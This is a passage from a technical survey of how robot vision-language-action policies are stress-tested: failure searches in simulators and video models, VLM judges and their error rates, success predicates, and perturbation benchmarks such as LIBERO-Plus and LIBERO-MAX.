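The physical comparisons above mostly test predictions of average failure rates. For a blue table, for example, RoboART or Veo predicts how often a policy fails on average across all scenes with a blue table. A failure search instead looks for one particular scene in which the policy often fails.

A video model can estimate a policy's overall failure rate accurately but be poor at identifying which scenes cause failure, because errors in individual scenes can cancel out. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 100 scenes, and the model misses 15 of those failures and wrongly predicts failure in 15 other scenes. Its predicted failure rate of 50% is correct, but 30% of its predicted failures are false alarms, and it misses 30% of the real ones.

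Zhang and colleagues tested something close to the second task in WorldFailBench. In the simulator, they moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and looked for neighbouring settings between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policy at both settings in each world model. The best of the seven models identified the harder setting in 69% of cases for position, 76% for size and 59% for orientation. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model underestimated the difference in success rate. Some underestimation is expected because the test includes only large changes, but errors this large are hard to explain that way. In one task, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned by a further 20 degrees. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage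 points.

World models also predicted failures at the wrong stage of a task. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of simulated rollouts, compared with 6% of those generated by the world model DreamDojo. The generated rollouts failed mostly at placing the block, so a developer who relied on them would collect the wrong demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues raise the related objection that red-teaming with edited images and generated video does not search over interpretable settings in a physics simulator. If Q-DEG finds a failure with the bowl 4 centimetres to the left, anyone can restore that scene exactly. An edited photograph has no such coordinates, so someone has to rebuild the scene by eye.

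### Searching inside the video model

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a failure search in generated video. It keeps the first image and the robot's actions fixed and searches over the random noise from which the video model generates its frames. For example, if a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may or may not spill. A single video will probably show the more common outcome, and StressDream searches for the less common one.

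The tester describes the unwanted event in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model estimates the probability that this has happened in the video. StressDream then adjusts the noise in ten steps to raise that probability. Without restrictions, these changes would soon produce noise that random sampling would almost never generate, resulting in absurd videos. A second term in the objective therefore keeps the statistics of the noise close to those of randomly sampled noise.

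On 100 recorded failures in six manipulation tasks, StressDream raised the share that the world model reproduced from 54% to 94%. But the test included no successful attempts, so a method that always showed a failure would have scored 100%. Other tests partly address this problem. In a simple driving simulation with known dynamics, StressDream rarely reported a collision for safe paths, but it often did when Seo and colleagues removed the term that keeps the noise normal. In the manipulation examples, it made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one.

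Seo and colleagues then trained π0.5 on 40 demonstrations per task, giving a tenth of the usual weight to those whose actions could lead to failure in the steered videos. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 rollouts per task. The low-weighted demonstrations had all succeeded when a person recorded them, so ordinary success labels would not have distinguished them from the others.

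StressDream can produce only failures that the video model has learned to represent. Seo and colleagues steered a driving model towards a crash, though it had not been trained on collisions. Its videos matched the description less well than unsteered videos from a model that had been trained on them. Similarly, a robot's world model that was never trained on a glass slipping may show a secure grip however long the search runs.

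## Software-style test generation and how failures are judged

In software testing, a test case combines an input with a rule, called the test oracle, for deciding whether the program's output is correct. For a robot policy, the input is a scene with an instruction. Software engineers who test VLAs write generators that produce many scenes automatically, and compare the generators by how many different failures each finds with the same number of rollouts. They also study the oracle, because these counts depend on how it classifies each rollout.

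### Random scenes: VLATest

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests VLAs by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Its generator can change ten things about a scene: the type, position and orientation of the target objects; the type, position, orientation and number of the other objects; the light's brightness; and the camera's position and orientation. It chooses these at random without using earlier outcomes, so it is not a failure search. A hand-written list excludes impossible tasks, such as putting an apple on top of a ball.

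The study ran 78,604 rollouts in 18,604 scenes. On average, the seven policies succeeded in 12.8% of attempts to pick up an object, 6.0% to move one object near another, 1.2% to put one on top of another and 0.5% to put one inside another. These results are now out of date, since the newest of the seven policies was the original OpenVLA from June 2024.

Wang and colleagues then reran each of the 1,434 scenes that a policy had passed, three times under different lighting and three times with the camera shifted. The policies passed 61.3% of the lighting reruns, in which brightness ranged from a twentieth of the usual level to 20 times it. They passed 34.0% of the camera reruns, in which the camera was moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees.

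Under changed lighting, OpenVLA passed only 36% of its reruns of the pick-up task but all 381 reruns of the task of moving one object near another. Two versions of RT-1, an older Google policy, show the same pattern. Policies this sensitive to lighting in one task are unlikely to be unaffected by it in another, so the change may not have shown up in the camera images in the second task.

Wang and colleagues judged whether they had tested enough by measuring how much of the table the target object's positions covered. Ten scenes covered about 10% of the table, and 1,000 covered all of it. But testing every position can still miss a failure that occurs only when a certain position is combined with a certain camera angle. Wang and colleagues also thought random placement was probably inefficient and suggested search-based methods.

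### Letting earlier failures choose the next scene: FATE-VLA

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) built such a search in *FATE-VLA*. In each scene, the policy has to pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a drinks can, placed at some position and orientation. This was the only task tested, so the results show differences between policies but can't show differences between tasks.

They compare their search with random testing and with adaptive random testing, an older software method that spreads the tests out. This method draws several candidate scenes, measures how far each is from the nearest scene already run, and runs the one with the largest distance.

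FATE-VLA begins the same way. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains a random forest, a set of 150 decision trees whose predictions it averages, to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. It retrains the forest after every rollout. A "sorting" version orders the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the forest expects to fail. A "weighted" version draws some of its candidates near earlier failures and gives each candidate $c$ the score

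$$\text{score}(c) = \alpha\, p_{\text{fail}}(c) + (1-\alpha)\, d(c), \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\; i/N),$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the forest's prediction, $d$ the distance to the nearest earlier scene (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and $i$ the number of the current rollout out of $N$.

Suppose candidate A has a predicted failure probability of 0.8 and a distance of 0.3, and candidate B has 0.5 and 0.9. Halfway through the budget, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and B scores higher, with 0.70 to A's 0.55. Near the end, $\alpha$ is 0.85, and A scores higher, with about 0.73 to B's 0.56. The search therefore explores distant candidates first and later favors those with a high predicted failure probability.

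The table shows the share of 200 rollouts that failed, as the median of ten runs.

| Policy | Random | Adaptive random | Sorting | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

In 200 rollouts of GR00T N1.6, the sorting version found about 131 failures, compared with 71 for random testing. Spreading the tests out added at most 1.5 percentage points, so nearly all of the gain comes from the forest. OpenVLA fails almost everywhere in this simulator, so a search has almost no room to improve on random testing.

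Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T result as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. Only the choice of scenes changed, not the policy, so neither figure is the policy's success rate in use. Because about a third of random rollouts already fail, even a perfect search can find failures only 2.8 times as fast, compared with a factor of 3,100 in the humanoid experiment. FATE-VLA also has no feasibility check, so if the arm can barely reach one corner of the table, the forest will learn to put objects there.

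### Counting different failures

To see how varied the failures were, Kanwal and colleagues also measured the share of table positions where at least one failure occurred. For GR00T N1.6, the sorting version found 83% more failures than random testing, but this share rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. Most of the extra failures must therefore have occurred at positions where random testing had already found some.

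The sorting version also rarely tried objects that the forest had learned were less risky. As a result, against GR00T N1.6, it produced failures with about 85% of the seven objects, compared with 96% for random testing and 97% for the weighted version.

*DreamTest* (2026), which tests reinforcement-learning agents instead of VLAs, uses a stricter count. Every method gets the same number of simulator runs to confirm its predicted failures, and exact replays of known failures don't count. A separate analysis checks whether the remaining failures involve different behaviour or are small variations of one failure. Two scenes with a carrot in different places may both fail because the gripper closes too early, but counting positions would treat them as two findings.

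### What a success predicate hides

All these counts rely on the simulator's success predicate, the logical condition that defines the goal. The predicate usually checks only where objects end up. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes rollouts in which the robot accidentally dropped the object beside a cabinet and the closing door then pushed it inside. The benchmark counted these as successes.

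A predicate also doesn't measure how far a rollout fell short. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) measures this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Each condition gets a signed margin, positive if it holds and negative if it doesn't. If two bowls must be at most 4 centimetres apart, a distance of 3 centimetres gives a margin of +1 and a distance of 6 gives −2. When two conditions must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two, so +1 and −2 give −2.

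One of their cases is a task from the RoboDojo benchmark, in which the robot has to stack three bowls and return its arms to where they started. The benchmark awards 100 points for the whole task, 15 if any two bowls are stacked upright with the gripper open, and 0 otherwise. π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 25 layouts, and all six failures received 15 points.

The margins show that these failures had little in common. In layout 7, the bowls were stacked and upright but the arms never returned, while in layout 18 the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four rollouts missed both requirements. A developer would need to teach the policy to return the arms in the first case and to place a bowl in the second. The combined margin would not show this difference because it gives only the worst condition and mixes centimetres with degrees, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit also record each requirement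 separately.

Success checks sometimes reject rollouts in which the robot has essentially done the task. In a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates, each mug's centre has to be within 30 millimetres of its plate's centre. π0.5 failed 5 of 50 rollouts, each time by less than 4 millimetres and with both mugs resting on their plates. Counting these as successes would raise its score from 90% to 100%. A failure search that uses only the pass/fail result could use up its rollouts finding near misses like these.

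Other successes are recorded too early, because LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the goal condition holds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let OpenVLA-OFT continue for one more second after each of its 47 successes in the mug task, and the condition held for the whole second in only 16. In one case the gripper was still holding the mug when success was recorded, and then lifted it off the plate again. The test is somewhat harsh, since the policy may never have learned what to do after finishing, but it shows that the goal condition can be met while the robot is still holding the mug.

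Margins would also give an optimiser such as CMA-ES the graded score it needs when every rollout succeeds. A tester could also use them to discard failures too small to matter.

### Verdicts without a hand-written goal

Someone must write a success predicate for each task, which limits how many tasks a generator can cover. Valle, Ali and colleagues automate this with software agents that write, assess and correct the checks, called oracles. For the instruction to store a bottle in the fridge, the oracle checks whether the robot opens the fridge, picks up the bottle, places it inside and closes the door. On two benchmarks, the oracles caught about as many failures as the original predicates and identified the step that went wrong.

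Metamorphic testing needs no definition of success. The tester runs a policy twice, with a change whose effect is predictable, and compares the two motions. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, use five such changes. Replacing "pick" by "grab", adding an object far from the target and slightly changing the light should leave the arm's path nearly the same. Telling the robot not to pick up the apple should change it. If the target object moves by $\Delta p$, the path should change by a proportionate amount,

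$$\alpha\lVert\Delta p\rVert \lesssim d_F \lesssim \beta\lVert\Delta p\rVert,$$

where $d_F$ is the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far apart two paths are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are limits that the tester sets.

In 9,320 pairs of runs, these metamorphic tests found several kinds of failure, including some in rollouts that completed the task. However, a policy passes if it misses the apple in the same way both times, and it may fail if it picks the apple up from the left in one run and from the right in the other. Valle, Segura and colleagues therefore recommend combining the tests with success predicates.

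### Vision-language models as judges

A physical robot or a generated video has no simulator state to check, so a person or a vision-language model has to watch each rollout and judge it. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 1,032 videos of simulated rollouts, with equal numbers of successes and failures for each task. This balance allows the error rates below to be calculated from the published precision and recall.

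| Task | GPT-4.1: successes called failures | GPT-4.1: failures called successes | Gemini: successes called failures | Gemini: failures called successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 75% | 5% | 27% | 57% |
| Pick up | 46% | 16% | 16% | 54% |
| Put in | 26% | 2% | 35% | 18% |
| Put on | 25% | 3% | 13% | 42% |

GPT-4.1 rejected many good rollouts and rarely accepted a bad one, while Gemini erred in the other direction, accepting more than half of the failures in two tasks. Typical mistakes were accepting rollouts in which an object almost reached its goal, or in which the robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket when the instruction specified Pepsi. The models' stated probabilities are little help in identifying mistakes, because GPT-4.1 gave its chosen answer an average probability of at least 0.97 in every task, and Gemini more than 0.999.

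*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) covers a wider range, with 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots. It scores 13 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

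Accuracy depended mainly on what the judge had to detect. Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On contact-rich assembly, no judge scored above 0.60. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

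Every judge trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Two of them labeled almost every case a failure. The general-purpose models tended to label ambiguous cases as successes, and Navasardyan and colleagues found that more reasoning did not remove this bias.

### What a biased judge does to a search

The effect of a biased judge on a failure search follows from a short calculation. Let $f(\theta)$ be the policy's true failure rate in scene $\theta$, $s$ the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and $u$ the share of successes that it wrongly calls failures. The failure rate that the search measures is then, on average,

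$$m(\theta) = s\,f(\theta) + u\,(1 - f(\theta)) = u + (s-u)\,f(\theta).$$

GPT-4.1 has $s \approx 0.95$ and $u \approx 0.75$ in the move-near task, so a scene in which the policy never fails would appear to have a failure rate of 75%. Scenes with true failure rates of 50% and 30% would appear to have rates of 85% and 81%. Their order is still correct, but telling these two scenes apart takes about 15 times as many rollouts as with a perfect judge.

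False alarms make up a larger share of reported failures when a policy is more reliable. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts, and the judge has GPT-4.1's error rates on tasks where the robot puts one object inside another. The judge would flag the 20 real failures along with about 255 successes, so 93% of the reported failures would be false.

The search itself is misdirected when $u$ varies from scene to scene. Suppose a policy fails 5% of the time in every scene, and the judge detects 90% of real failures. The judge wrongly rejects 10% of successes in ordinary scenes but 60% in scenes where the rim of a basket hides the object. The measured failure rate is then 14% in ordinary scenes and about 62% in scenes with the hidden object. A search that rewards failure verdicts will favour the hidden-object scenes and report a weakness that the policy does not have. Running the policy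 again in the reported scenes corrects for chance results but not for this error, because the judge repeats it.

A judge that is biased towards success steers the search away from real weaknesses. If it detects dropped objects but not pegs that stop just short of the hole, the search will collect drops and rate the peg scenes as safe. A method like Q-DEG, which retrains the policy on its own successes, would also add failed insertions to the training data.

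A tester can limit both problems by using a different judge for the final list than for the search, ideally a person or a simulator predicate. This second judge must also check scenes the search rated safe, because checking only the reported failures would not reveal the missed ones.

### ROBOGATE: mapping where a controller starts to fail

Even a perfect oracle cannot show why a policy failed, and this matters a great deal for a result Kim (2026) reports in *ROBOGATE*. Kim works at AgentAI, which offers this kind of testing, and so has an interest in results that show a need for it.

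The first part of the study tests a scripted controller rather than a VLA. The controller picks and places objects in the simulator Isaac Sim while eight settings vary, including the friction, mass and size of the object and the number of obstacles. Kim first spread 10,000 rollouts of a Franka arm evenly over the full range of settings, and the controller succeeded in 33.3% of them. He then divided the range of each continuous setting into ten intervals, kept those with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 rollouts within them. A search for the worst case would instead target the settings with the lowest success rates.

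From the combined data, Kim derived the friction coefficient at which an object of mass $m$ kilograms has a 50% chance of success:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

The formula gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. Kim's text has 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula. The rule is easy to use when choosing rubber pads for a gripper.

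The benefit of the second stage is less clear. A model that predicts failure from the settings ranked a random failure above a random success 78.0% of the time with data from both stages and 75.4% with data from the first stage alone. Kim gives the same 75.4% for 10,000 and for 20,000 evenly spread rollouts, so the gain may come from the focus on the boundary or from twice as much data.

### Seven policies, no successes

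Kim then tested seven VLAs in 68 Isaac Sim scenes, 20 of them ordinary and 48 with difficulties such as dim light, clutter or transparent objects. All seven failed in every scene, while the scripted controller succeeded in all 68. One of the seven was a GR00T N1.6 checkpoint that Kim had fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, where it succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because a policy with a 10% success rate would have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing 68 times in a row. Kim concludes that benchmark performance does not predict readiness for industrial use.

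The zeros could also come from the test set-up. All seven policies also failed in the 20 ordinary scenes, so the added difficulties cannot be the cause. Only one of the seven was the LIBERO-trained checkpoint, and a VLA often fails completely in a new camera view and workspace until it is trained on them.

The fine-tuned GR00T checkpoint is the more interesting case. Kim states at one point that the environment, camera, instruction and starting conditions were the same in both simulators, but later lists different object models, materials, table layouts and camera placements. Several details of the set-up could each produce a zero:

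- The checkpoint expects images from a front camera and a wrist camera. Kim describes one camera, which captures the screen, and doesn't explain what replaced the wrist image.
- The software multiplies every policy's movements by the same factors, 0.02 metres for position and 0.05 radians for rotation, although the policies learned from different robots and controllers. A factor that is too small would leave the gripper short of the object every time.
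- Isaac Sim renders light, shadows and materials differently from MuJoCo, LIBERO's simulator, and calculates contact differently.

The failures are consistent with such a mismatch. In all 68 rollouts, the GR00T gripper closed without touching the object. It closed after 2.2 seconds on average, while the scripted controller needs 4.1 seconds to do the task. Another policy, SmolVLA, collided with something in 66 of 68 scenes, and Kim suspects a mismatch in the scale of the actions.

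The scripted controller's perfect score of 68 shows that the arm can do the tasks. Kim argues that it also rules out a fault in the test software, but a scripted controller computes joint angles from a known target position, so it needs neither the camera images nor the conversion of a VLA's output into movements. A fault in either would not change its score.

### The control run that would separate the explanations

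The most informative control would be a LIBERO-Spatial scene copied into Isaac Sim with the same objects, layout, instruction, camera positions and action scale. If the GR00T checkpoint succeeded there, the change of simulator alone could not explain the zeros, and the cause would have to be the cameras, the layout or the control interface. If it failed, three more runs would narrow down the cause.

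| Control run | What a failure would point to |
|---|---|
| Replay a recorded LIBERO demonstration in the copied scene, without any policy | Action scale, arm controller or contact physics |
| Run the checkpoint in LIBERO itself, but through ROBOGATE's software | The conversion of actions or the handling of images |
| Run the checkpoint in the copied scene, but give it images rendered by MuJoCo | A cause other than Isaac Sim's rendering |

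In the first of these runs, the tester should compare the arm's path as well as the outcome, because a small difference in contact can make a replayed grasp fail even when the interface works.

To measure how brittle the policy is in ROBOGATE's scenes, somebody would still have to record demonstrations in the 20 ordinary scenes, fine-tune the checkpoint on them and confirm that it succeeds in new layouts of the same kind. Testing it in the 48 harder scenes would then show how much dim light or clutter reduces its success rate. Kim's advice to test a policy in the environment where it will be used is sound whichever explanation is right. But a failure search needs a policy that succeeds somewhere in the search space, because it can't identify worse scenes when every scene has a failure rate of 100%.

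## Fixed perturbation benchmarks and how the scores compare

Most published robustness scores for VLAs come from fixed lists of altered scenes, not from failure searches. The designers choose the alterations in advance and don't adapt them to a policy's results, so a list can miss the conditions where that policy does worst. But every policy runs the same list, so their scores can be compared. The first policies tested on these lists did very badly. Policies from 2026 do much better on some lists but still fail often on others.

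### LIBERO-Plus: from 16% to 85%

Fei, Wang and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus in 2025. Its 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks cover seven factors: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background texture, image noise and object layout. According to *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a policy runs each variant once, and its total score is the share of all variants in which it succeeds. Factors with more variants therefore count for more.

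*Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) lists the following success rates, in per cent. The last four columns each cover a single factor of LIBERO-Plus.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Camera | Robot's start | Light | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.0 | 31.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 73.2 | 68.8 |
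| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 98.5 | 82.4 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 98.9 | 84.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 84.6 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 86.0 |

OpenVLA, a 2024 policy, almost never succeeds after a camera change, but this result doesn't show how π0.5 or Cosmos-Policy would perform. π0.5 still fails five times as often on LIBERO-Plus as on standard LIBERO (15.4% against 3.1%). Standard scores would not have predicted the gaps between policies on LIBERO-Plus. For example, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are less than two points apart on standard LIBERO but 27 points apart on LIBERO-Plus.

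Gains on top of π0.5 have been small. *FAVR* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a module that gives the policy features from a video model. After training on 14,347 perturbed demonstrations, it raised the total from 84.22% to 85.05%, a gain of 83 variants out of 10,030. If only the totals are known, two policies near 85% must differ by about one percentage point for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Results for the same policy also vary between papers. Wu and colleagues measured π0.5 at 68.4% on changed cameras, which is 3.6 points below the figure in the table. That gap is larger than the 2.1 points their module gained on that factor.

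Changing how a policy processes images produces larger gains. Feng and colleagues' method weakens the parts of an image that matter little for the instruction. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's score from 69.6% to 72.6% without training on perturbed scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five random seeds. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* reports a 9.7-point gain on changed cameras for a policy built on a network that reconstructs 3D geometry from images.

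### LIBERO-PRO: does the policy replay a motion?

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to test their suspicion that policies were replaying memorised motions. It changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the table. The position test swaps two objects, so a robot that repeats its old motion reaches for the wrong one.

On the benchmark's leaderboard, OpenVLA, π0 and two other policies score zero on almost every position and task test, and π0.5 averages 11% on them. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the overall score doesn't show this. OpenVLA totals 52% and π0.5 totals 53%, although OpenVLA solves none of the position or task tests. OpenVLA still scores on the other tests because a replayed motion works when only the wording or an object's appearance changes.

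The best policies no longer score zero. Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on 132,610 simulated demonstrations in which nearly every object is placed somewhere new, and a separate network gives the policy a list of objects with their positions. RageVLA scores 72% in total, or 73% for a larger version, and averages 55% on the position and task tests. To test whether the policy uses the positions, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the list but left the camera images correct. Success on the LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas shuffling the list would not have affected a policy that replayed a stored motion.

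Singh and Kanjilal both work for the company behind RageVLA, and the model's lead over π0.5 depends partly on the test set-up. On the leaderboard's task tests, RageVLA averages 52% and π0.5 averages 1%. But π0.5 averages 26% in an independent evaluation that took its instructions from the same source that Singh and Kanjilal used. Using that score would cut RageVLA's lead by about half. RageVLA does worst on the longer tasks when the appearance of objects is changed, and appearance is the one factor that its training data did not vary.

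### LIBERO-MAX: changes in the middle of a task

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO alter the scene before the rollout begins. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, alter it while the robot is working. Each of their 8,000 cases consists of two rollouts with the same start and the same actions until the gripper comes within 18 centimetres of a chosen object. One rollout then continues normally. In the other, one of eight events occurs: the target or its destination moves, the camera shifts, the light changes, noise appears in the images, the scene's visual theme changes, extra objects appear, or an obstacle blocks the way. If $Y_i^0$ and $Y_i^1$ are the outcomes without and with the event (1 for success), the average effect is

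$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y_i^1 - Y_i^0\right).$$

The events lowered the success rates of fourteen policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%, and MolmoAct2, the best of the fourteen, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. The starting rates are low because the cases come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO and already contain other changes. Moving the target caused the largest drop for 11 of the 14 policies.

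The average loss can make a weak policy look robust. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, 11.0, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of cases without an event, and the event turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. For MolmoAct2, the event turned 20.8% of successes into failures, or 1,336 cases. MolmoAct2 also solved 264 cases only when the event occurred, so a small disturbance can change an outcome in either direction.

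Zhang and colleagues also moved the camera before the first action, to separate the effect of a new view from the effect of changing the view during the task. π0.5 succeeded in 79.5% of these cases with the original view, 51.3% with the new view from the start and 55.3% when the view changed midway. Most of the loss therefore comes from the new view itself, but the change also contributes. Across the three policies in this experiment, 84 cases succeeded both with the original view throughout and with the new view throughout, and failed only when the camera moved during the task.

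Success stayed at least 11 points lower with an event than without one at every observation interval Zhang and colleagues tried, so observing the scene more often did not solve the problem. X-VLA did better with less frequent observations. It succeeded in 10.8% of event cases when it received new images every two actions and in 39.2% when it received them every sixteen.

### Six changes at once

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, examined whether tests of single changes predict what happens when several changes coincide, such as a slipped camera and a failed lamp. They altered the camera, the light, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording of the instruction, at three levels of severity. For each of 400 combinations of a starting layout and a set of changes, a policy made one rollout with each change alone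 and one with all six together.

Let $Y_a$ be the outcome with change $a$ alone and $Y_{\text{sim}}$ the outcome with all six. The study compares

$$S_{\text{conj}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{a=1}^{6} Y_a\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{sim}}\right],$$

the share of cases that survive every change separately and the share that survive all of them together. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, the two shares differed by only a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests that the single tests predict the combined one. Case by case, they did not. In 13.5% of cases the policy passed all six single tests and failed the combined one (an emergent failure). In another 13.75% it failed a single test and passed the combined one (a compensated success). Over all policies and severities, up to 34.5% of cases changed outcome in one of these two ways.

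Chance explains part of this for policies that generate their actions from random noise, because six rollouts have more opportunities to fail than one. VLA-JEPA passed all six mild single tests in 88% of cases. If its failures there had been pure chance, at about 2.1% per rollout, about 12% of cases would have counted as compensated successes and 1.9% as emergent failures. The observed rates were 8.75% and 9.75%, so the compensated successes could all be luck, but the emergent failures were about five times as common as chance alone would produce. Sawada and Kasahara got similar rates when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds, but this doesn't rule out chance, since rates produced by chance would also stay similar.

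Emergent failures are a reason to search over several settings together, as Q-DEG does with 25 settings, because testing one change at a time cannot find them. They accounted for three quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures under six mild changes.

### A mirror on the table

A search over several settings still covers only the settings people include in it. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop to scenes from another benchmark, RoboDojo. Five policies succeeded in 61% to 73% of rollouts without a mirror, and adding mirrors lowered their success rates by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points on average. The policies sometimes reached for an object's reflection instead of the object.

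An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the experimenters repeated the rollouts for two of the policies with plain panels of the same size in the same place. The table shows successes out of 120 rollouts. The counts for plain panels were calculated from the published numbers of cases that failed only with the mirror or only with the panel.

| | Nothing added | Plain panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
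| WALL-OSS, one panel | 81 | 31 | 26 |
| WALL-OSS, two panels | 81 | 41 | 18 |
| Awomo-0.5, one panel | 73 | 28 | 19 |
| Awomo-0.5, two panels | 73 | 47 | 8 |

With one panel, most of the drop in success occurs even when the panel isn't reflective. With two panels, reflections account for 23 of the 63 lost successes for WALL-OSS and 39 of 65 for Awomo-0.5. Two plain panels reduced success less than one did, for no obvious reason. The mirrored tabletop is better evidence of a weakness in the policies because it doesn't obstruct the arm. All five policies lost between 17.5 and 62.5 percentage points on it, with Rex-M1 Preview falling from 66.7% to 4.2%. On physical robots, π0.5 and another policy also did worse overall with an upright mirror or a mirrored tabletop.

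Q-DEG could run for a year without finding this weakness. Its settings include the colour of the highlights on a surface, but no combination of its 25 numbers makes a second bowl appear in the table. In general, if a search space $\Theta$ is part of a larger one $\Theta'$, then

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta} P^{\text{fail}}(\theta) \le \max_{\theta\in\Theta'} P^{\text{fail}}(\theta),$$

and a search within $\Theta$ provides no information about the size of the gap. LIBERO-Plus has no mirrors either. A person had to think of them. Once someone adds the mirror's position and angle to the search space, an optimiser can look for the worst placement.

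### One policy, seven scores

π0.5 has been through most of these tests, and its results range from nearly perfect to very poor.

| Conditions | How they were chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO-Spatial | Benchmark's default | 98.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Fixed list | 84.6% |
| LIBERO-MAX, with the event | Fixed list | 65.7% |
| Eva-VLA, objects turned at random | Random | 65% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Fixed list | 53% |
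| Q-DEG's scenes | Search against π0.5 | 38.0% |
| Eva-VLA, objects turned by the optimiser | Search against π0.5 | 14% |

The tests use different tasks, so the exact differences between their scores mean little. But the two Eva-VLA rows share the same tasks, so the gap between them shows the effect of optimising the rotation. The permitted changes matter as much as the search. Under Eva-VLA's optimised lighting, π0.5 still succeeded 88% of the time, more often than on LIBERO-Plus's fixed list of changes.

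### Scenes that fail by luck

Searches often report how many failing scenes they found, and luck can inflate this count. Suppose a policy fails 1.6% of the time in every scene, so that no scene is harder than any other. With four rollouts per scene, the probability of seeing at least one failure and at least one success is

$$1 - 0.984^4 - 0.016^4 \approx 6.2\%.$$

A tester who tries 800 scenes would therefore report about 50 "failing environments" for a policy that has no special weakness. Nearly all of those 50 scenes would show exactly one failure in four attempts, so the policy's recorded success rate in them would be about 75%. In new rollouts of the same scenes, it would be 98.4%.

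Running the reported scenes again removes most of those that failed only by chance. Suppose 100 of the 800 scenes have a true failure rate of 50% and the other 700 have a rate of 1.6%. The first four rollouts give mixed results in about 88 of the hard scenes and 44 of the easy ones, so a third of the reported scenes are false finds. If the tester runs each reported scene four more times and keeps those with at least one new failure, about 82 hard scenes and 3 easy ones remain.

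Zhao and colleagues measured success rates on new rollouts, so those rates are free of this bias, but their counts of usable scenes come from the first four rollouts. They filtered their randomly sampled scenes the same way, keeping only those that had already produced a failure. π0.5 scores 77.4% on the scenes they kept, and its success rate over all the random scenes was almost certainly higher.

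### Why the stronger policy got the lower score

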